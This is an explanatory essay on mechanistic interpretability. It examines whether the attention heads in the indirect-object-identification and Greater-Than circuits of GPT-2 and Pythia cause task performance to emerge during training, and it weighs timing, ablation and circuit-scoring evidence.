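# Whether the attention heads in a task circuit cause task performance to emerge during training

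## Attention heads, task circuits and how both are followed through training

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. It gains its abilities during training, a long series of small adjustments to its internal numbers (its weights). Some abilities appear within a short part of training instead of building up evenly. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who study which computations inside a network produce its behaviour, have traced several such abilities to small groups of components called attention heads. Certain heads take on a recognisable function at about the time the model becomes able to do a task that uses them. Some researchers conclude from this that the heads are responsible for the new ability. To judge that inference, readers need to know what a head computes and how researchers measure a head's function and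 a model's skill at a task.

### Inside a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In each layer the attention heads and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) compute something from the vector at a position and add the result to it. This running total is the residual stream. For a standard layer, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, give an update that amounts to:

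h_new = h_old + Attn(h_old) + MLP(h_old + Attn(h_old))

Each head and MLP adds its output to the vector at each position, so the final vector is the starting vector plus all of these outputs. It therefore makes sense to ask how much a single head contributed, although a rescaling step called layer normalisation makes the answer less exact. The model converts the final vector at the last position into one number, called a logit, for each token in its vocabulary. Exponentiating the logits and dividing each result by the sum of the exponentials gives the probability of each possible next token.

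Attention heads are the only components that carry information from one token position to another. A head computes a query at the current position and a key at each position up to and including it. The match between the query and each key determines that position's attention weight, and the weights are positive and sum to one. The head also computes a value vector at each position, averages the values using those weights, and adds a transformed version of the average to the residual stream at the current position. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) describes these operations with two matrices, the QK matrix, which determines where the head attends, and the OV matrix, which determines what it writes. If a head puts 0.9 of its weight on the token "Mary", it writes mostly a transformed copy of the residual stream at "Mary". Wang and colleagues studied GPT-2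 small, an OpenAI model with 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

An MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function and multiplies the result by another matrix. Roughly, heads move and combine information, while MLPs transform it and retrieve stored facts. Heads never do a task alone. When Wang and colleagues removed all the MLPs after the first layer of GPT-2 small, the model could no longer do the task they were studying, though it could still do the task when they removed any single MLP other than the first.

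### What the heads do in one sentence

In the indirect object identification (IOI) task, the model receives "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary". A person could do this by listing the names, crossing out the one that occurs twice and giving the other. Wang and colleagues found 26 attention heads in GPT-2 small that together do something close to this.

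A previous-token head writes into each position which token came before it. At the word "and", for example, it records in the residual stream that the previous token was "John". When "John" appears again, an induction head's query matches that position, so the head attends to "and". Normally it would then raise the logit of "and", following the pattern that if B came after A earlier, B will come after A again. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, define an induction head by these two properties, which they call prefix matching and copying. They test for both on repeated sequences of random tokens, where the model cannot rely on memorised phrases.

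In the IOI sentence, however, the induction heads have an unusual role, because the "and" they would normally predict is not the answer. According to Wang and colleagues, these heads' output signals that "John" is a repeat and indicates where the first "John" was. Duplicate-token heads produce a similar signal more directly, by attending from the second "John" to the first. At the final word "to", S-inhibition heads (S for subject) pass the signal to the name-mover heads, which reduces the name-mover heads' attention to "John".

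The name-mover heads do the last step, which is to attend to a name and copy it to the output. Across the test sentences, the name-movers in GPT-2 small put an average attention weight of 0.59 on the correct name. The model also has backup name-movers, which do not normally copy the correct name to the output but do so when an experimenter disables the regular ones.

Copy-suppression heads instead attend to an earlier token that the residual stream already favours as the next word, and lower that token's logit. *Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) identified this behaviour. It hurts task performance in GPT-2 small, where the favoured token is the correct name. *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (Tigges, Hanna and colleagues, 2024) found that it helps in the Pythia family of models. There, both names already have high logits before these heads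 act, and the heads lower the logit of the more repeated name, "John". The same function can therefore help or harm performance on the same task, depending on the rest of the model.

Two further kinds of head have no specific role in the sentence about John and Mary. *Successor Heads* (Gould, Ong and colleagues, 2023) describes heads that increment tokens with a natural order. When such a head attends to "Monday", it raises the logit of "Tuesday", and it increments numbers and months in the same way.

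Function-vector heads matter when a prompt teaches a task by example. Given "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:", the model has to represent that the task is to name capitals. Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, found that a small number of heads carry this information in compact form. The sum of those heads' outputs is a function vector, and adding it to the residual stream for a prompt with no examples can make the model carry out the task anyway. *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025) used the top 16 heads for the smallest models it studied, from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, and 80 for the largest. It did not get function vectors to transfer tasks to example-free prompts in the Gemma 3 models.

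### Two tasks and their measures

The usual measure for IOI is the logit difference, the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. If a model gives the right name, "Mary", a logit of 16.0 and the wrong name, "John", a logit of 12.5, the logit difference is 3.5. Each name's probability is the exponential of its logit divided by the same total, so the total cancels in their ratio, and "Mary" is e^3.5, or about 33, times as probable as "John". Wang and colleagues measured a mean logit difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small across 100,000 sentences, and the right name had the higher logit in 99.3% of them.

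A value of zero means that the model does not favor either name. The measure leaves out every other word in the vocabulary, so it can rise while the model still gives both names almost no probability. The trained GPT-2 small gave the right name a mean probability of only 49%.

Greater-Than comes from Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, who gave GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17". A sensible continuation is any two-digit number above 32. With many right answers and many wrong ones, a difference between two logits will not do, and the score is a probability difference:

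score = [p(33) + p(34) + … + p(99)] − [p(00) + p(01) + … + p(32)]

If a model puts 0.80 of its probability on the valid endings and 0.15 on the invalid ones, it scores 0.65. Zero is a poor baseline here, because a model that spread its probability evenly over all hundred endings would score 0.67 − 0.33 = 0.34 on this sentence without comparing any years. Heads also account for only part of the behaviour. Tigges and colleagues describe induction and successor heads as supporting it, but Hanna and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small the last MLPs raise the probability of the later years.

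Tigges and colleagues also followed two other tasks, choosing "he" or "she" for a person mentioned earlier and making a verb agree with its subject. Both depend mainly on MLPs, so they are less useful for questions about heads.

### Circuits, ablation and patching

A circuit is a small set of components and connections that reproduces most of a model's behaviour on one task. A proposed circuit is faithful if it does this. To test faithfulness, Tigges and colleagues run the model on the normal sentence but replace the activations (the intermediate values) on every connection outside the circuit with those the model produces on a corrupted sentence. For IOI, the corrupted sentence is "When John and Mary went to the store, Mary gave a drink to", where the right answer is "John". The replaced activations favour the wrong name, so if the model still prefers "Mary", that preference comes from the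 circuit. For Greater-Than, they change the last two digits of the starting year to 01, which removes the reason to avoid early years.

To build the circuit, they first score every connection using edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which estimates from gradients how much corrupting that connection would change the task measure. They then search the highest-scoring connections for the smallest set that keeps at least 80% of the whole model's performance, with an upper limit of 5% of all connections.

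A circuit can pass the faithfulness test and still be incomplete. If a model has two identical mechanisms in parallel, either of which suffices, a circuit that contains only one of them passes the test but omits the other. Wang and colleagues therefore also asked for completeness, meaning that the circuit and the model should still behave alike when the same heads are removed from both. Their own circuit scored well on faithfulness, reaching 87% of GPT-2 small's logit difference. But a targeted search found sets of heads whose removal made the circuit and the model differ by up to 3.09 logits, compared with an original logit difference of 3.56. Tigges and colleagues did not run this check, which takes a lot of compute, and acknowledge that there is no definitive way to verify completeness.

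A head can be removed, or ablated, in more than one way. Zero ablation sets the head's output to zero, but later components may depend on the head's average output, and Wang and colleagues found the results noisy. Mean ablation replaces the output with its average over a reference set of sentences. Wang and colleagues' reference sentences have the same grammar as the IOI sentences but use three different names, so the average preserves the information that a name is in that position but not which name it is.

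Activation patching is the general operation, with ablation as a special case. One runs the model on an input, replaces the activations of some components S with values from elsewhere (usually a run on the corrupted sentence), lets the rest of the computation proceed, and compares. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, slightly simplified, with M for the task measure:

effect of S = M(normal run) − M(run with S replaced)

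If the logit difference is 3.5 in the normal run and 1.2 after patching one head, that head's effect is 2.3. Path patching measures the effect of a single connection by changing what one head sends to another while leaving the first head's other outputs alone. Wang and colleagues used it to work backwards from the output to the name-movers, then to the S-inhibition heads, then to the induction and duplicate-token heads.

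All of these operations act on a model whose weights stay fixed. They show what that model is using at that moment.

### Two meanings of in-context learning

Alongside IOI, the other ability that researchers have tied closely to particular heads is in-context learning, and the term covers two things. Olsson and colleagues distinguish them and choose the broader one: a model predicts late tokens in a text better than early ones, because it has more context to go on. Here "loss" is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next, so lower is better. The in-context learning score compares two positions, on average over many texts:

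in-context learning score = loss at the 50th token − loss at the 500th token

Olsson and colleagues vary the order of subtraction. In the order above, a higher score means more in-context learning. They report a score of about 0.4 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms) for trained models of many sizes. At that score, the model gives the correct token about one and a half times as much probability at position 500 as at position 50, as a geometric average. Olsson and colleagues chose the two positions somewhat arbitrarily and found that other choices led to the same conclusions.

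The narrower meaning is few-shot learning. The prompt contains a few solved examples of a task and one unsolved case, and the measure is accuracy on the unsolved case. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) follows Todd and colleagues in distinguishing few-shot tasks by whether copying can solve them. In an extractive task, the answer appears in the prompt. For example, the answer to "foil car purple: foil, pen cloud window:" is "pen". In an abstractive task, the model has to generate the answer, as with "Cairo" in the capitals prompt above.

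When a task has only a few possible answers, the right one often appears by chance among the solved examples in the prompt, so a model can gain accuracy by repeating answers it has already been shown. Şahin and colleagues therefore also test with prompts in which no example has the same answer as the unsolved case.

Few-shot accuracy and the drop in loss from early to late tokens in a text need not increase together. A model could become much better at repeating names and phrases from earlier in a document, which lowers the loss at token 500, without becoming any better at inferring a new task from three examples.

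### Following heads and abilities through training

To see when heads and circuits appear, researchers need checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at intervals during training. Most work on how heads develop in IOI and Greater-Than relies on Pythia, a suite of openly available models introduced in *Pythia* (2023). Models of every size in the suite have the same architecture and were trained on the same data in the same order. Tigges and colleagues examined models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters.

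Each Pythia model has 154 checkpoints. Eleven are from steps 0, 1, 2, 4 and so on, doubling up to 512, and the other 143 are from every thousandth step from 1,000 to 143,000. Each step covers 2.1 million tokens, for a total of 300 billion. From step 1,000 on, neighbouring checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart, so researchers can't tell the order of two events that fall between them. Those who train their own models can save checkpoints more often. Şahin and colleagues used Pythia's training settings and saved one every 100 steps, or about every 210 million tokens.

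At each checkpoint one can measure the task directly. For the heads one needs a head score, a number for how strongly a head shows a given function. The one for induction heads is the prefix-matching score. Take s random tokens and repeat them, leaving off the last: r₁ r₂ … r_s r₁ r₂ … r_(s−1). Write A(j, k) for the attention weight from position j to position k. In the form that Şahin and colleagues use:

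prefix-matching score = [A(s+1, 2) + A(s+2, 3) + … + A(2s−1, s)] / (s − 1)

With s = 4, the sequence has seven tokens. The first token repeats at position 5, where an induction head should attend to position 2, which holds the token that followed the first occurrence. At positions 6 and 7, the head should attend to positions 3 and 4. If these three attention weights are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, the score is 0.8.

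Other functions have scores of their own, and each leaves something out.

| Head | What the score measures | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | Average attention weight on the token just before | What the head writes |
| Induction | Prefix matching, as above | Whether the head raises the logit of the token it attends to |
| Name-mover (Wang and colleagues) | How often a name would be among the top five logits if the head attended only to that name | Whether the head does attend to the name |
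| Copy-suppression (McDougall and colleagues) | Share of the head's effect on ordinary text that survives when one ablates everything but copy suppression | Whether suppression helps the task at hand |
| Successor (Gould and colleagues) | Share of pairs such as Tuesday and Wednesday where the head raises the right successor above all other candidates | Whether the head attends to the relevant token |
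| Function-vector (*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*) | How far the head's average output on correct examples restores the right answer when the examples have shuffled answers | The head's importance for any single task, since the score averages over 37 |

Unlike most of the other scores, the function-vector score measures an effect on the model's answers. *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) obtains it by patching, with 100 prompts per task. The name-mover score is computed from the head's weights and describes what the head would do under ideal attention. For this reason, when Tigges and colleagues examined the IOI circuit closely, they counted a head only if it scored above 10% on the test for its function and ablating it also lowered the logit difference.

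They use a looser procedure to plot how heads develop over training. At each checkpoint they find the circuit, sum the scores for a given function over all its heads, and then normalise the sums across checkpoints. Summing makes sense because individual heads gain and lose functions during training. The normalised curve shows when a function grows, but not how strong it is in absolute terms. It also depends on which heads the circuit search selected, and Tigges and colleagues caution that circuits from early checkpoints, where the model still does the task badly, generally mean little. The curve is therefore least reliable just before the ability appears.

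## The argument from timing, premise by premise

Two studies provide most of the argument for inferring from timing that attention heads cause an ability to emerge. Olsson and colleagues argued this for induction heads and in-context learning, with many reservations, and Tigges and colleagues argued it with fewer reservations for the heads in the IOI and Greater-Than circuits.

### Induction heads and the in-context learning score

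Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through one training run each. Most were small models of one to six layers, some without MLPs. Six were larger, with 13 million to 13 billion parameters. In models with more than one layer, the in-context learning score stays below 0.15 nats until about 2.5 billion tokens, reaches roughly 0.4 by about 5 billion, and then hardly changes. They also scored the heads for prefix matching at each checkpoint. Heads with high scores appear abruptly in the same window, which for the large models is 1 to 2% of the way through training.

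The overall loss, which otherwise falls at an ever slower rate, also drops more steeply for a while in this window, leaving a visible bump in the curve. Olsson and colleagues also recorded each checkpoint's loss on 10,000 individual tokens as a vector and plotted these vectors along the two directions in which they vary most. A model's path through this plot turns sharply in the same window. A one-layer model has no bump and no turn. It can't form induction heads, which need a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and its in-context learning score never rises much.

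The paper also examines which predictions change, using the first paragraph of a Harry Potter novel. After the window, the model is much better at completing "Dursleys", a word that has already occurred in the text. It is worse at the first "Mrs Potter", because each earlier "Mrs" came before "Dursley". The second change is more informative because general improvement would not explain it, whereas an induction head would push the model towards that mistake. This is only one paragraph, though, and the paper presents it as an anecdote.

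Their causal argument starts from the observation that the two changes occur together in models of many sizes. Two sharp changes are very unlikely to coincide that often by chance, so they are almost surely connected. The simplest explanation is that induction heads produce most of the rise. More than 75% of the final score arises within the window, so one might naively credit the heads with that share.

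They caution that they had only 14 or 15 checkpoints for the large models, so the match in timing is weaker evidence there. Some third development might also produce both changes. And the mechanism could change after the window even though the score stays flat. The loss at the 50th token, the score's baseline, keeps improving during training. A drop of 0.4 nats from a lower starting point is probably harder to achieve, so other mechanisms may be contributing by then. They therefore think the case for induction heads is stronger at the time of the transition than at the end of training.

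They also checked for an outside trigger and report that the window does not match any scheduled change in the training settings. This is not quite right for the small models, where the transition falls between about 1 and 3 billion tokens and the learning rate (which sets the size of each weight adjustment) is still rising until 1.5 billion. The large models and a second training dataset show the same pattern, so the schedule is unlikely to fully explain the transition.

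Olsson and colleagues also have causal evidence, from ablations and from an altered architecture. But they rate the timing evidence alone as medium in strength and correlational for models of every size.

### Name-movers in the Pythia models

Tigges and colleagues first tested Pythia models on IOI and Greater-Than at successive checkpoints and found that models of very different sizes learn each task after a similar number of tokens. They then asked whether the development of particular heads causes these learning curves.

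To find the relevant heads they needed a circuit at every checkpoint. The direct method would corrupt one connection at a time and rerun the model, but the number of runs then grows with the size of the model. Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG) estimates all the effects from a fixed number of passes through the model. For a connection from component u to component v, the estimate is, in essence:

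score(u → v) = (corrupted output of u − normal output of u) · (average gradient at v)

The gradient is the rate at which the task measure changes when the input to v changes slightly. Multiplying it by the change in u's output estimates how much corrupting the connection would change the task measure.

EAP-IG averages the gradient over several points between the normal and the corrupted input because a single gradient describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose the measure equals x up to x = 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, and that corruption moves x from 3 to 0. The measure falls by 1, but the gradient at x = 3 is zero, so using that gradient alone would give an estimate of zero. The gradient is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so its average is 1/3 and EAP-IG's estimate is −3 × 1/3 = −1, which is correct.

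Tigges and colleagues used these estimates and the 80% threshold to find a circuit at each checkpoint, then plotted the summed scores of its heads.

In most models, induction heads emerge soon after 2 billion tokens, as in the earlier result, and Greater-Than performance follows immediately. Successor heads emerge at about the same time. Name-movers appear between 2 and 8 billion tokens, during or just before the rise in IOI performance. Copy-suppression heads appear on the same timescale, though their speed and strength vary between models.

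The conclusion of Tigges and colleagues is that "we can be reasonably sure" these heads are responsible for the emergence of performance. Their argument has two premises:

1. These heads are the main contributors to the model's performance on the task.
2. They emerge at the same time as performance, or just before it.

Therefore they are responsible for the emergence of performance.

The argument infers a likely cause. Each premise supports the conclusion, but together they do not prove it. Timing alone cannot identify the cause, because too many changes happen at once during training. For example, successor heads, which increment numbers and weekdays, emerge within a few checkpoints of IOI performance. The first premise rules them out as a cause, because incrementing plays no part in choosing between "John" and "Mary".

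For IOI, that premise has good support. In the Pythia models from 160 million to 2.8 billion parameters, name-mover and copy-suppression heads account for over 70% of the direct effect that all heads together have on the logit difference. (A direct effect is one that reaches the output without passing through later heads or MLPs.) But Tigges and colleagues computed this share only at checkpoints where every type of head had already appeared in the circuit, so it doesn't cover the period when performance was rising. It also excludes the direct effect of the MLPs.

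For Greater-Than the premise is weaker, since Hanna and colleagues found that the last MLPs in GPT-2 small raise the probability of the later years. Tigges and colleagues left MLPs out of the timing comparison because researchers understand their general behaviour poorly. That is a sensible reason to study heads, but it limits the comparison to components that already have a score. An MLP that developed at the same moment would not appear in it.

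### What the checkpoints can put in order

The spacing of the checkpoints limits how well we can tell whether heads emerge with performance or before it. Around the window for name-movers, Pythia has checkpoints at about 1.1, 2.1, 4.2, 6.3 and 8.4 billion tokens. The window covers the three from 2.1 to 6.3 billion, or four if we include the one at 8.4 billion.

In the simplest case, the heads and the performance each appear at a single moment. If a change is absent at 2.1 billion tokens and present at 4.2 billion, it happened somewhere in between. Comparing two such changes gives the following.

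| What the checkpoints show | What may have happened |
|---|---|
| Heads and performance first appear at the same checkpoint | Either came first, by up to 2.1 billion tokens |
| Heads appear one checkpoint before performance | Heads came first, by anything from almost nothing to 4.2 billion tokens |
| Heads appear two checkpoints before performance | Heads came first, by 2.1 to 6.3 billion tokens |

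Tigges and colleagues report that name-movers emerge "during" the rise in IOI performance, but performance may have begun to rise first, because neighbouring checkpoints are 2.1 billion tokens apart. That gap is large at this stage of training. It contains 1,000 weight updates and is nearly as long as the whole transition that Olsson and colleagues describe, which takes about 2.5 billion tokens. The cases in which heads appear a checkpoint before performance rises are better evidence because they establish the order, though hardly anything about the delay.

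Real changes are also gradual, so the order can depend on how high a curve must climb before we count it as having emerged. Suppose a head score and a logit difference both climb in a straight line from 2 to 8 billion tokens. If heads count as present at 10% of their final level and performance at 50%, the heads emerge at 2.6 billion tokens and the performance at 5 billion. The curves are identical, so the lead of 2.4 billion tokens comes entirely from the choice of levels. Establishing an order would require applying the same rule to both curves and trying several levels.

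The same problem is worse in the large models of Olsson and colleagues. For the four smallest of the six, the gap between checkpoints roughly doubles each time, with checkpoints at about 1.1, 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, so only one lies between 2.5 and 5 billion. The two largest models train on more tokens per step after 2.1 billion, so their checkpoints are even further apart. For all six models, the data can establish that both changes happened in the same short part of training, but not which came first.

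The small models provide a much better test of timing because their checkpoints are only 50 steps, or about 50 million tokens, apart. That puts about 40 checkpoints between 1 and 3 billion tokens. Induction heads and in-context learning still rise together when measured at these short intervals.

For the second premise, order matters mainly because the argument would fail if performance had clearly risen before the heads emerged, since the heads could not then have started the rise. The Pythia checkpoints could have revealed a large lead by performance and showed none, but they would have missed a lead of several hundred million tokens. Saving checkpoints every 100 steps, as Şahin and colleagues did in their own training runs, would give ten measurements for every one from Pythia.

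### Scoring only the heads inside the circuit

A different difficulty concerns how Tigges and colleagues build their head curves. The objection below is an analysis of the procedure, and it does not establish how large the effect is in practice. The height of a curve before normalisation is:

curve at checkpoint t = sum of the head scores at t, over the heads in the circuit at t

This sum can rise because heads already in the circuit get higher scores, or because heads that already had high scores enter the circuit. Only in the first case are heads forming. Entry into the circuit depends on whether a head contributes to performance at that checkpoint, so heads tend to enter when performance rises.

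A head could have a name-mover score of 0.8 from 2.1 billion tokens onward, while the S-inhibition heads, which steer it away from "John", form only by 6.3 billion. Until then, the head copies "John" about as often as "Mary", so it doesn't increase the logit difference, and a search for connections that affect the logit difference will probably miss it. Once the S-inhibition heads are in place, the head becomes useful and the search includes it. A curve that counts only the heads found by the search then rises from 0 to 0.8 at 6.3 billion tokens. Name-movers seem to emerge together with IOI performance, even though the head's own score has not changed since 2.1 billion.

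Name-movers are especially prone to this problem because their score ignores where a head attends, so many heads may pass the test. Olsson and colleagues note that even one-layer transformers contain quite a number of copying heads. Induction heads also copy, and they belong to the IOI circuit. A sum of name-mover scores over the circuit could therefore rise when induction heads form, at around 2 billion tokens, making name-movers seem to emerge earlier than they do. The two errors are in opposite directions, but they need not cancel in any particular model.

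Tigges and colleagues call early circuits generally "not meaningful", and the 80% rule shows why. If a trained model has a logit difference of 3.5, a circuit must preserve 2.8 of it, which is a real test. If an early checkpoint has a logit difference of 0.1, the circuit must preserve only 0.08. If the logit difference varied from sentence to sentence with a standard deviation of 1, the standard error of its average over the 70 IOI sentences they used would be 1/√70, or about 0.12, which is larger than the logit difference itself. Almost any set of connections might then pass, and the heads in it would have no special relation to the task.

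Yet a claim about emergence depends on the low part of each curve. Saying that heads emerged at 4 billion tokens implies that they were absent before, and a circuit found in a model that can't do the task is poor evidence that they were.

This cannot explain all of the coincidence. For the curve to be high at 8 billion tokens, heads with the right function must exist by then, although the procedure can distort the date at which they appear to have formed. The results for induction heads also agree with those of Olsson and colleagues, who measured prefix matching without first selecting heads by their use in a task. The name-mover result has no such independent check.

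A simple remedy, in principle, is to compute the name-mover score for every head at every checkpoint and check whether the high-scoring heads were present before performance rose. Computing the score doesn't require a circuit. Tigges and colleagues come closest to this with a plot of individual heads in Pythia-160m, which has 160 million parameters. The plot shows a head in layer 4 taking on the name-mover function after about 4 billion tokens. This is better evidence than the summed curve, although it comes from a single model.

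### Whether the jump comes from the measure

Some researchers doubt that sudden gains in ability are real. In 2022 Wei and colleagues reported abilities that seemed to appear abruptly. According to Barez and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that these jumps came from discontinuous measures. Accuracy on exact answers can jump while the probability of the correct tokens rises smoothly.

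For example, suppose a task requires five correct tokens in a row, and the model gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others. Its accuracy on the task is then p⁵.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a fully correct answer |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.03 |
| 0.6 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 0.33 |
| 0.9 | 0.59 |

The left column rises in even steps, while the right column stays near zero and then rises sharply. That sharp rise could occur without any sudden change inside the model.

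According to Barez and colleagues, this explains some but not all reported jumps. Later studies observed sharp transitions in continuous measures, in the loss on single examples and in internal representations. They consider it an open question which jumps in behaviour reflect real changes in mechanism.

The dispute matters here because two sharp rises in the same 2% of training are better evidence of a causal link than two slow ones. Curves that both rise slowly throughout training will always overlap, so their overlap means little. If the sharpness came from the measures, the argument from timing would lose much of its force.

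The argument uses good measures of performance. The in-context learning score, the logit difference for IOI and the probability difference for Greater-Than are all continuous, and none requires an answer to be fully correct. The probability difference needs a little more care because it flattens as it nears its maximum. With only two possible answers, logit differences of 1, 2 and 4 give probability differences of about 0.46, 0.76 and 0.96. A steady gain in the logit difference would therefore look like an early rise followed by a plateau.

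Some of the head scores are continuous, and others have cutoffs. Prefix matching is an average of attention weights, and the copy-suppression score compares probability distributions, so both are continuous. The name-mover score counts how often a name is among the top five logits, out of tens of thousands of tokens. A head could raise a name from rank 10,000 to rank 6 without changing the score, then get full credit for raising it one more place. The successor score also has a cutoff, since a pair such as Tuesday and Wednesday counts only if the right successor beats every other candidate. Averaging over many names or pairs makes the jump less abrupt, but the concern that Schaeffer and colleagues raised about abilities still applies to these two scores, because the apparent date of formation depends in part on where the cutoff is.

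There is also evidence that performance can change abruptly even when the heads behind it develop gradually. Barez and colleagues describe controlled experiments by Singh and colleagues (2024) in which many heads gradually develop induction-like behaviour, and the sharp change appears only in the sum of their contributions. In other cases, the internal change comes well before the change in performance. When small networks learn modular arithmetic, for example, a circuit for the general solution grows during a long plateau in which performance on new problems stays poor.

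This weakens the second premise as a test of responsibility. Heads that caused an ability to emerge might have formed long before it did, or so gradually that their formation has no clear date. If the responsible heads don't always form when the ability emerges, a match in timing is weaker evidence that a given set of heads is responsible.

### Heads that fade while performance holds

Head functions and task performance rise together, but Tigges and colleagues found that the function of successor heads eventually weakens while performance on Greater-Than does not decline. Other head functions weaken too. Anyone who takes the shared rise as evidence that the heads are responsible for performance needs to explain why performance doesn't fall when their functions weaken.

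They suggest that fewer heads may show successor behaviour later in training while each has a larger effect on the logits. This is possible because the successor score does not measure how strongly a head raises the right answer's logit. They do not test the suggestion, but one could do so by multiplying each head's score by its effect on performance and checking whether the sum across heads stays level during training.

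Individual heads in Pythia-160m suggest a second mechanism, replacement. The layer 4 head that became a name-mover after 4 billion tokens suddenly stops being one at 30 billion. The main successor head, in layer 5, loses its function towards the end of training, just as a head in layer 11 shows more of it. The overall procedure for IOI stays much the same through such changes. Tigges and colleagues think self-repair, in which other components make up for a lost one, may contribute, but they don't settle on a mechanism.

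Some of the decline may also come from the measurement, because circuit sizes fluctuate during training with no clear pattern. If a later circuit contains fewer heads, the sum can fall even if no head has changed.

None of this refutes the argument, since a head can start a behavior that others later carry on. But "these heads" in the conclusion has to mean whichever heads hold the role at the time, not a fixed set that introduced the ability and has supported it ever since. The heads found by analyzing the final model may therefore differ from those that held the role when the ability appeared.

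### Why larger models do not learn faster

Beyond a certain size, bigger models do not learn a task after fewer tokens. On Greater-Than, all models above 160 million parameters learn at about the same rate. On IOI, models with 410 million to 2.8 billion parameters learn fastest. There seems to be a similar limit on how early the heads form, and given the shared timing, Tigges and colleagues suggest that this may be what limits performance.

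If so, a model that learns IOI late should also form its name-movers late. The Pythia models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters could test this, because they learn IOI more slowly than the middle-sized ones, with curves like that of Pythia-160m. But Tigges and colleagues did not look for circuits in these two models because of the cost, so the head curves stop at 2.8 billion parameters.

They also found a ceiling on four sets of multiple-choice questions, covering science, physical common sense and pronoun reference. Nobody has linked these tasks to name-movers or successor heads as Wang and colleagues linked name-movers to IOI. Perhaps each task has its own heads that form at a limited speed, but since the same ceiling appears on so many tasks, it is at least as natural to look for something that limits them all.

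### The argument at its best

The same pattern recurs across Pythia models whose sizes differ by more than a factor of ten, and across the 34 models studied by Olsson and colleagues, which include models with and without MLPs and two different training datasets. The one-layer models have no induction heads, and they also show no large rise in in-context learning. Coincidence is therefore no longer a serious explanation for induction heads, and it is an unlikely one for name-movers.

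The repetitions across model sizes are not fully independent, because all the Pythia models saw the same data in the same order, as did all the models that Olsson and colleagues trained on a given dataset. The repetitions show that the result does not depend on size, but they leave open whether the timing depends on the data.

The model's architecture also makes the causal reading more plausible than timing alone does. In IOI the answer is a name from earlier in the sentence, and only attention heads can carry it to the final position. If the test sentences use each name equally often as the right and the wrong answer, a model cannot beat chance unless some head carries the relevant information forward. The heads therefore had to change in some way before performance could rise. Name-movers carry the name forward as the task requires, and they appear at about the time performance rises.

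But that argument covers every head the task needs, and name-movers are only the last step in the circuit. Without S-inhibition heads, nothing would make a name-mover favor "Mary", and S-inhibition heads themselves depend on induction or duplicate-token heads. If these parts develop at different times, performance rises when the last of them is in place. Tigges and colleagues plot four kinds of head over training, but not S-inhibition heads. So even if heads made IOI possible and name-movers formed at the right time, the formation of S-inhibition heads could still have set off the rise.

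## Four things "responsible for the emergence of performance" can mean

Tigges and colleagues conclude that certain heads are responsible for the emergence of performance. "Responsible" could mean any of four things, each of which implies a different outcome if the heads were different.

| Claim | What it means | What would make it true |
|---|---|---|
| Implementation | At a given checkpoint, the model's performance runs through these heads | If someone disabled the heads at that checkpoint and changed nothing else, performance would drop |
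| Formation | The rise in performance between two checkpoints came about through the change in these heads | If the heads had stayed as they were while the rest of the model changed exactly as it did, most of the rise would be missing |
| Necessity | Had these heads not formed, performance would not have emerged in that training run | If something had stopped the heads from forming and training had gone on, performance would have stayed near chance until the end of the run |
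| Timing | When these heads form determines when performance appears | If the heads had formed a billion tokens earlier or later, performance would have appeared earlier or later by about as much |

The formation and necessity claims are easy to confuse because both are about what would have happened if the heads had never changed during training. In the formation claim, the rest of the model still changes as it did in the actual training run, whereas in the necessity claim it can train differently and may learn the task in some other way.

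### What ablation in a finished model can establish

Ablating heads in a finished model tests only the implementation claim. Barez and colleagues make this point about induction heads. Removing one from the final model shows that it is necessary for the behaviour at that checkpoint, but this doesn't support the stronger claim that the formation of the induction circuit caused the capability to develop. (Their "necessary" refers to one checkpoint, whereas the necessity claim in the table is about a whole training run.)

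The implementation claim can be true while another claim is false. Suppose again that the name-movers are in place early and performance rises only when the S-inhibition heads form. Ablating the name-movers after that destroys performance, but they did not change when performance rose, so the implementation claim is true and the formation claim is false. The same can happen when heads are replaced over time, as in Pythia-160m, because the heads that copy the name at the end of training may have played no part in the first rise.

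The necessity claim is false if training would have given the same function to some other head. The timing claim is false if performance was waiting for something else. Suppose performance appears as soon as both name-movers and S-inhibition heads exist:

time of performance = the later of (time of name-movers, time of S-inhibition heads)

If name-movers form at 4 billion tokens and S-inhibition heads at 6 billion, performance appears at 6 billion, when both are in place. Moving the name-movers to 3 or 5 billion doesn't change when performance appears. If the name-movers form last, at 6 billion, each billion tokens of delay postpones performance by a billion. Forming them earlier makes performance appear earlier only until the S-inhibition heads are the last to form. So even when the timing claim is true, it is probably true only over a limited range of formation times.

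A head can also satisfy the necessity claim without implementing anything at the final checkpoint. Other heads might be unable to form without it, even though the finished model no longer uses it. Ablating heads at the end of training would not identify such a head.

Ablation can mislead even about the implementation claim. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) warns that code inserted at the wrong point in the model can ablate the wrong quantity, and that once accuracy reaches its floor, further damage doesn't show. It also recommends controls, because removing part of a network can disrupt a task without revealing anything specific about that part's function.

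### An invented example with two checkpoints

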